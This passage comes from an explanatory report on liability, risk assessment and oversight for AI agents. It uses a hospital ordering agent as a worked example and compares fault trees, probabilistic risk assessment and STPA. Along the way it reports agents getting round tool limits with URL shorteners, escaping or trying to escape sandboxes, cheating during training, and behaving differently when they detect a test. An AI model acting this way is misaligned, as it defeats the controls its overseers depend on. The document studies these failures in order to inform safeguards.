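The banned argument is hard to tell from the permitted ones. Defendants cannot excuse themselves by arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they may be able to argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do. According to the legislature's own analysis, the bill is meant to rule out the claim that an AI acted unforeseeably, yet the text expressly allows evidence on foreseeability. Courts will have to decide how far defendants can still use the agent's autonomy as a defence by presenting it as a question of foreseeability. The law is most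 useful against a company that relies solely on the agent's independence and says nothing about its own testing or the permissions it gave the agent.

According to the legislature's analysis in September 2025, the autonomy defence had not been legally tested. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about refunds, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal made the airline pay. Other well-known rulings also concern systems that produce text, such as *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York judge penalised lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. None of these rulings settles who pays when an agent takes a series of actions and other companies' agents respond to them.

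### Where jurors put the blame

A legislature can stop a defendant from blaming the AI, but jurors may still blame it. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror judged two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

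Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. Three of them gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript at first, then went different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror's second answer | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
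| Third juror's second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror moved all of the AI's share to the deployer. The second spread it among the others in proportion to their existing shares. The third raised the victim's and user's shares and lowered the deployer's. If a court cut the victim's compensation by her share of the fault, she would receive $90,000 of a $100,000 loss under the first juror's split and $75,000 under the third's. In a state that bars compensation for any victim who is partly at fault, she would receive nothing under any of the three.

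Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share went to the victim, the user or both. That figure includes answers like the second juror's, which only kept the proportions the same. After allowing for such proportional changes, leakage remained in 26 of 95 answers (27%). This is the fairer measure unless one already believes that deployers should take all of an AI's blame. Some of the remaining leakage may be ordinary inconsistency, since no comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list.

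The researchers also told some jurors about rules under which a small change in fault can cross a threshold and greatly affect who pays. These jurors crossed the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not learned of it. One juror lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to be paid, and gave almost the same explanation as before. None of the jurors who explained such a change mentioned the money.

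Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable without leading jurors to invent fault. The evidence is encouraging but thin. They estimated that the rule shifted verdicts by 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −6.4 to 7.5. The rule also wouldn't help a victim who was assigned the AI's blame, which happened in 23 of the 97 answers without any of that blame going to the user. Real jurors also deliberate together and might talk one another out of such changes.

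Carro and Lagnado's experiments about an AI that hacks bank accounts suggest that how a lawyer describes a system could also matter. When the AI chose both its goal and its methods, participants rated its causal role at 78 and the user's at 48. The ratings were similar when the user had set a harmless goal (80 and 51). Participants judged a developer much the same whether it had ignored worrying test results or never run the tests.

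In another version, the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. Ratings of the user's causal role fell from 51 to 25, and ratings of the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The two groups took part in separate studies and differed in average age by almost eight years, so something else may explain some of the drop. But a hospital's lawyers would still have good reason to describe the model, the harness and the stock system separately before they got to the manager who let the agent cancel orders.

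## What must a risk assessment count when an agent chooses its own actions?

Courts look at an agent after it has done harm, but the hospital had to decide in advance whether to let an agent cancel orders. Organisations often make such decisions using a list of known failures. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a common version, in which assessors score each failure by its severity, probability and ease of detection, then rank the failures by score.

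This works well for a pump, which can fail in a limited number of ways, but less well for the ordering agent, because misreading a number has no fixed severity. The mistake may do no harm if the agent only reports stock levels, but a patient may go without treatment if the agent can cancel orders. If the supplier starts reassigning cancelled goods within a second instead of a day, the same misreading becomes more dangerous even though nothing at the hospital has changed.

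The list also leaves out routes that nobody thought of. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. An assessor might have listed "the agent fetches a page it should not", but probably not this method. According to *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), agents also fail because of how software coordinates their work, how their internal state changes and how their surroundings respond. An assessor therefore has to ask what the agent can reach and how much harm it could do there by any route.

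### What to add to the list

| What to assess | A possible measure | A matching safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Occasions per day on which the agent could cause the harm | A rate limit |
| Permissions | The largest loss that the agent's access allows | Spending limits, and access only for the current task |
| Reversibility | The time and cost of undoing each kind of action | Rollback, or a hold before the action takes effect |
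| Detection lag | Time from a harmful action to its discovery | Complete traces and live monitoring |
| Correlated errors | The share of the agent's mistakes that its checker also makes | A different kind of check |
| Dependence on outside systems | How long work can continue if each system is wrong or unavailable | Structured handoffs and a manual fallback |
| Reviewers' capacity | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch on a normal day | Fewer and more important requests |
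| Harm to outsiders | Losses to people who never chose to use the agent | Agent identification and a way to complain |

A structured handoff is a message with required fields, such as a quantity, a unit and the time of the count, instead of free prose.

### How exposure turns rare failures into daily ones

In July Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs a day would include about 43 harmful ones.

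Six runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were independent, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 93 a day. But four of them affected the same organisation in the same exercise. Counting those four as one incident leaves three incidents in total and halves the estimate to 21 a day.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them from training or from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Counting the fourth incident, there were seven harmful runs, or about 1 in 69 million. At that rate, a million runs a day would produce one harmful run about every ten weeks. The July rate comes from tests in which a model without its usual safeguards had instructions to break into something and might have had internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts recorded nothing so risky. An assessor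 should pick the denominator whose runs most resemble the situation she is worried about.

The hospital should therefore count the agent's decisions about whether to cancel an order, not every order or message. Suppose the agent makes four such decisions a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong. The hospital should expect a wrong cancellation about every 250 days. A vendor whose agent runs in 200 such hospitals should expect one on most days, so it has to treat the failure as routine even though a single hospital may reasonably consider it a rare accident.

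### When a test finds no failures

*What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* imagines a charity's agent that handles donors' records and leaks nothing in 10,000 tests. This is good news, but it doesn't show that the agent will never leak anything. If the chance of a leak in each test is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n clean tests we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests the limit is 0.03%, which would still allow 300 leaks a day at a million uses a day. An agent that failed once in 23,500 runs on average would have a 65% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Ruling out that rate with the same confidence would take about 70,000 clean tests.

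The hospital has an easier job. With the costs assumed earlier, its agent should cancel without checking only if it misreads fewer than about 1 record in 990. Nearly 3,000 correct readings in a row would support an error rate that low, and a pharmacy could take the test records from its own files.

The rule applies only if the tests are independent. If the pharmacy ran 100 records 100 times each, it would have 10,000 results but perhaps only 100 independent ones, and the limit could be closer to 3% than 0.03%.

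The rule also depends on the tests resembling real use, which they often don't. The pharmacy's old records may all have units, while a new supplier's do not. The vendor may update the model after the tests. Some models behave differently when they classify their surroundings as simulated. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety test actually measured and which claims that supports. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim that one model is safer than another is only as sound as the test behind it.

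Test rates can also be higher than the rates in ordinary use. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test, in 1.5% of runs. But Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model had to escape to finish the task. A customer who used the model to summarise documents should expect a much lower rate.

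The same September Axios article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included successful and unsuccessful attempts to get past restrictions, both in internal tests and in the real world. The number is alarming, but it can't be converted to a rate without the number of runs. If 1.5% of runs led to an incident, for example, 20,000 incidents would imply about 1.3 million runs. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but some harm may have gone unnoticed, as the Philadelphia police did not know about their false tip for 81 days.

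Researchers have two ways to learn more about rare failures without running millions of tests. One is to extrapolate from a smaller sample. Anthropic notes that developers may test a model on thousands of examples before it answers billions of queries a day, and its researchers have tried to forecast rare behaviour from such tests. The other is importance sampling, which DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes. Testers deliberately choose situations where failure is likely, then weight the results by how common those situations are in real use. If the ordering agent misreads 10% of records without a unit, and 1% of real records lack one, it misreads about 0.1% of all records for this reason. The method depends on knowing that 1%, and it can miss a kind of failure that nobody thought to test.

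### What the safeguards achieve and what they cost

Limits on permissions are useful because they work even if nobody foresaw the failure. If the hospital's agent can cancel only one order a day, of at most 50 vials, a misreading can stop at most 50 vials that day. But staff then have to handle larger cancellations themselves, including those the agent would have handled correctly.

There is some evidence that isolation works. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests of unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandbox to reach something it should not. Models exploited some misconfigurations but compromised no outside system. OpenAI's models, however, had escaped a sealed sandbox through an unknown flaw. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence and added others, including software that blocks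 suspicious actions before they run. It also asked outside testers to check that each task is solvable, because agents that cannot finish a task tend to look for a way round it.

These measures took time away from other work. Anthropic stopped outside security tests of unreleased models until it had new rules, and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Before the incidents came to light, it had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams had paused most new features. A hospital would spend far less, but would still have to take staff off other work.

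Rollback works best when one organisation controls everything involved. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to cheat, so it went back to an earlier version and lost three days of training. The hospital can't restore its supplier's stock this way. If the supplier held cancelled goods for a day, the hospital could reverse a cancellation, but the supplier would have to leave 300 vials idle and might want payment.

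Rollback also depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how AI companies say they oversee their own coding agents and questioned whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time. Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that complete traces make it easier to find out afterwards what happened. But a trace may contain passwords or patients' names, so the hospital would have to protect traces as carefully as its other records.

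Human reviewers need enough time to check each request. If a pharmacist needs three minutes per request, she can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If the agent sends 400, she has 72 seconds for each. The hospital can measure the effect by planting a few wrong cancellations among the real ones and counting how many she stops. Anthropic found that its specialist reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. In April it had stopped all changes to those tasks for about a month, because new ones were arriving faster than its systems could vet them, and it found problems in more than 10% of them.

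A hospital that adds a second agent as a checker should test it on records that the first agent misread, because the two may share errors. Safeguards can also weaken together. Carlucci and colleagues describe how one set of policies controls an agent's permissions, its monitoring and the review of its work. Under pressure to work faster, managers may allow a few exceptions, remove alerts that have never caught anything and leave the review rules unchanged as the workload grows. Each change is reasonable, but after a year the same mistake may get through every check. Counting the exceptions and recording their age would make the gradual weakening easier to notice.

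The evidence for structured handoffs is mostly indirect. In Wang, Wu and colleagues' example, a required field would have made it easier to see where agents dropped the five-minute walking limit. Such a field would also take fewer resources than the filter that worked well for Xie and colleagues, but it would catch fewer errors, because an agent can fill in the wrong unit.

Identifying agents mainly helps outsiders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how OpenAI's ChatGPT agent adds a cryptographic signature to its web requests so that websites can verify their source. With a similar signature, the Philadelphia police could have known immediately that software had sent the tip, if their website had checked for one. Identification is harder when a system creates agents that exist only briefly. It also doesn't compensate anyone, so an assessor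 should still include outsiders' losses in the harm from a mistake.

### Three methods, one hospital

A **fault tree** starts with an unwanted outcome and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to a study of nuclear reactors that US regulators published in 1975. In a simple tree for the hospital, a patient goes without the antibiotic if the delivery is lost and the depot is empty. The delivery is lost if the hospital's agent wrongly cancels it or the supplier's agent wrongly drops it.

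The tree has two minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events sufficient to cause the outcome. One combines an empty depot with a wrong cancellation, and the other combines it with a wrongly dropped delivery. Keeping a reserve at the depot would therefore protect the patient from either agent's mistake.

The same tree can help identify causes after an accident. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, show how minimal cut sets give rise to actual causes as Halpern and Pearl define them. For the lost delivery alone, each agent's mistake is a cut set, so an assessor can tell in advance that the but-for test could fail if both mistakes happened.

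The weakness appears when the assessor assigns probabilities. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels 5% of deliveries and the depot is empty 2% of the time. If the two are independent, they coincide for 0.1% of deliveries. But in the story, the cancellation set off the rush that emptied the depot. If half of wrong cancellations do that, the two coincide for 2.5% of deliveries, which is 25 times as many. A fault tree can include this connection only if the assessor already knows about it. Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees partly because the method traces accidents to failed parts. In the story, the other hospitals' agents did nothing that their owners would call a failure.

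**Probabilistic risk assessment** estimates how likely each path to harm is and how much damage it would do. It often combines fault trees with event trees, which start from a first mistake and follow it forward past each safeguard. Suppose the agent wrongly cancels 50 of 1,000 deliveries. A reviewer as alert as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts would stop about seven. If half of the other 43 led to a shortage, there would be about 22 shortages. If the hospital instead stated the unit in the stock record, and this prevented nine in ten misreadings, the agent would wrongly cancel five deliveries, leading to two or three shortages.

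Of the methods here, this one shows most clearly which safeguard to choose. But the result depends on including the right paths, and Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, warn that an AI system can fail in ways that were not in the diagram. They also note that there is little past data. In their version, assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and write down their assumptions. For the hospital, "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10" would reflect the uncertainty better than 2.2%.

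Dependence between events is also a problem here. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five inputs has ten pairs of inputs that might be correlated, and a model with ten inputs has 45. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

**System-theoretic process analysis (STPA).** The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA to find accidents that come from poor control rather than broken parts. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out its five steps, which for the hospital might go as follows:

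1. Define the loss and the hazard. The loss is a patient without treatment, and the hazard is low stock with no delivery on the way.
2. Draw who controls what. The manager controls the ordering agent, which controls orders, and the supplier's agent controls the goods. The manager gets a monthly report on expired medicine.
3. Look for unsafe actions. The agent might cancel when stock is low, or the manager might stop the agent only after the supplier has moved the goods.
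4. Ask why these could happen. The stock figure has no unit, and the manager's report shows waste but not shortages.
5. Turn the answers into requirements. Every stock figure must have a unit, the manager must see shortages, and the supplier must wait before reassigning cancelled goods.

An analyst using a fault tree could easily miss the manager's report because nothing about it is broken. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), each AI may be working exactly as it was trained and still create a hazard. When Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to coding agents inside an AI company, one unsafe action they identified was a shutdown command that came after the agent had already done the damage. The command could be late because of a slow approval procedure or a warning stuck in a queue, even if every person and program did its job.

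STPA doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, and Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank their findings because they lacked the data. They also expect different analysts to produce different lists. The choice of boundary matters especially. If the hospital includes only its own staff and software, the analysis will find the missing unit but not the rush at the depot.

For a first attempt, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests giving one or two people a single threat to analyse. It says that someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The hospital could sensibly start with STPA, invite the supplier to take part, and estimate probabilities only for the few paths where an estimate might change the decision.

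### Do the numbers create false precision?

In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) try to connect how a failure spreads with an estimate of the remaining risk. They multiply five factors, including the frequency of a threat and its severity, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls. For a warehouse robot that might hit something, the controls made a catastrophe about a third less likely, and the risk score was 2,563,283. They say the scores are only for comparison and do not represent money or physical damage, but a busy manager could easily mistake a seven-digit score for a measurement.

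*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, particularly when people use them to compare very different risks. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that nobody can list all the relevant events for the most advanced AI, and that probabilities lose much of their meaning when the possible outcomes are unknown.

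Supporters of numerical risk estimates reply that verbal ones are often worse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that a prediction containing a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong than a numerical one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) concedes that its estimates are very uncertain, but publishes them in the hope that experts will see exactly where they disagree.

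The reply is convincing when assessors publish the inputs as well as the result. Readers who know that Anthropic found six harmful runs in 141,006 can object to the choice of runs and calculate a different rate, which they couldn't do if they were given only "43 a day". Rough numbers can also be good enough for a decision. In the hospital example, the unit field prevented 90% of wrong cancellations and the reviewer prevented 13.6%. Even if the field were half as effective and the reviewer twice as effective, the field would still prevent more.

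The objection is much stronger for catastrophes. If losses are heavy-tailed, an assessor who left out one very rare event could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Readers could not see that from a single total, so she would do better to list the paths she considered and say which ones she could not estimate.

### What official guidance asks for

The Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks. In short, organisations should give an agent only the access it needs for its current task, make it identifiable, keep tamper-evident records of what it does, test it before and during use, and ensure people can understand it, stop it and reverse its actions. The report assigns separate tasks to agent developers, the organisations that use agents and the cloud companies that host them. It describes its findings as exploratory and practices for systems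 of several agents as among the least developed.

It also summarises what governments ask for:

- **Singapore:** A framework for agents calls for human approval at important checkpoints. These include high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour, as well as limits that users set themselves.
- **European Union:** The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and to let people interrupt them, for example with a stop button.
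- **China:** A national framework calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" when AI operates with a high degree of autonomy.
- **United States:** A risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for an explicit decision on whether to deploy a system, with minimum standards for its performance.

Under the Singaporean framework, the hospital's cancellation should have waited for a person's approval, because nobody could reverse it once the supplier had moved the goods. But approval alone may achieve little when requests are frequent, so the companion report recommends reviewing riskier actions more closely. It also acknowledges that an organisation could follow all ten principles and still harm people who had nothing to do with its agent.

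Two US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report serious incidents. According to Jackson and colleagues, California's SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also covers severe harms. California's law has been in force since January and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From 1 January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours, and its law applies to large developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

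These deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the time it takes to notice one. Neither law would require the hospital to report its shortage, because the hospital doesn't develop advanced models. Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to ask developers for regular figures as well, such as the time between an alert and a response, each reviewer's workload, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of the figures could help an attacker.
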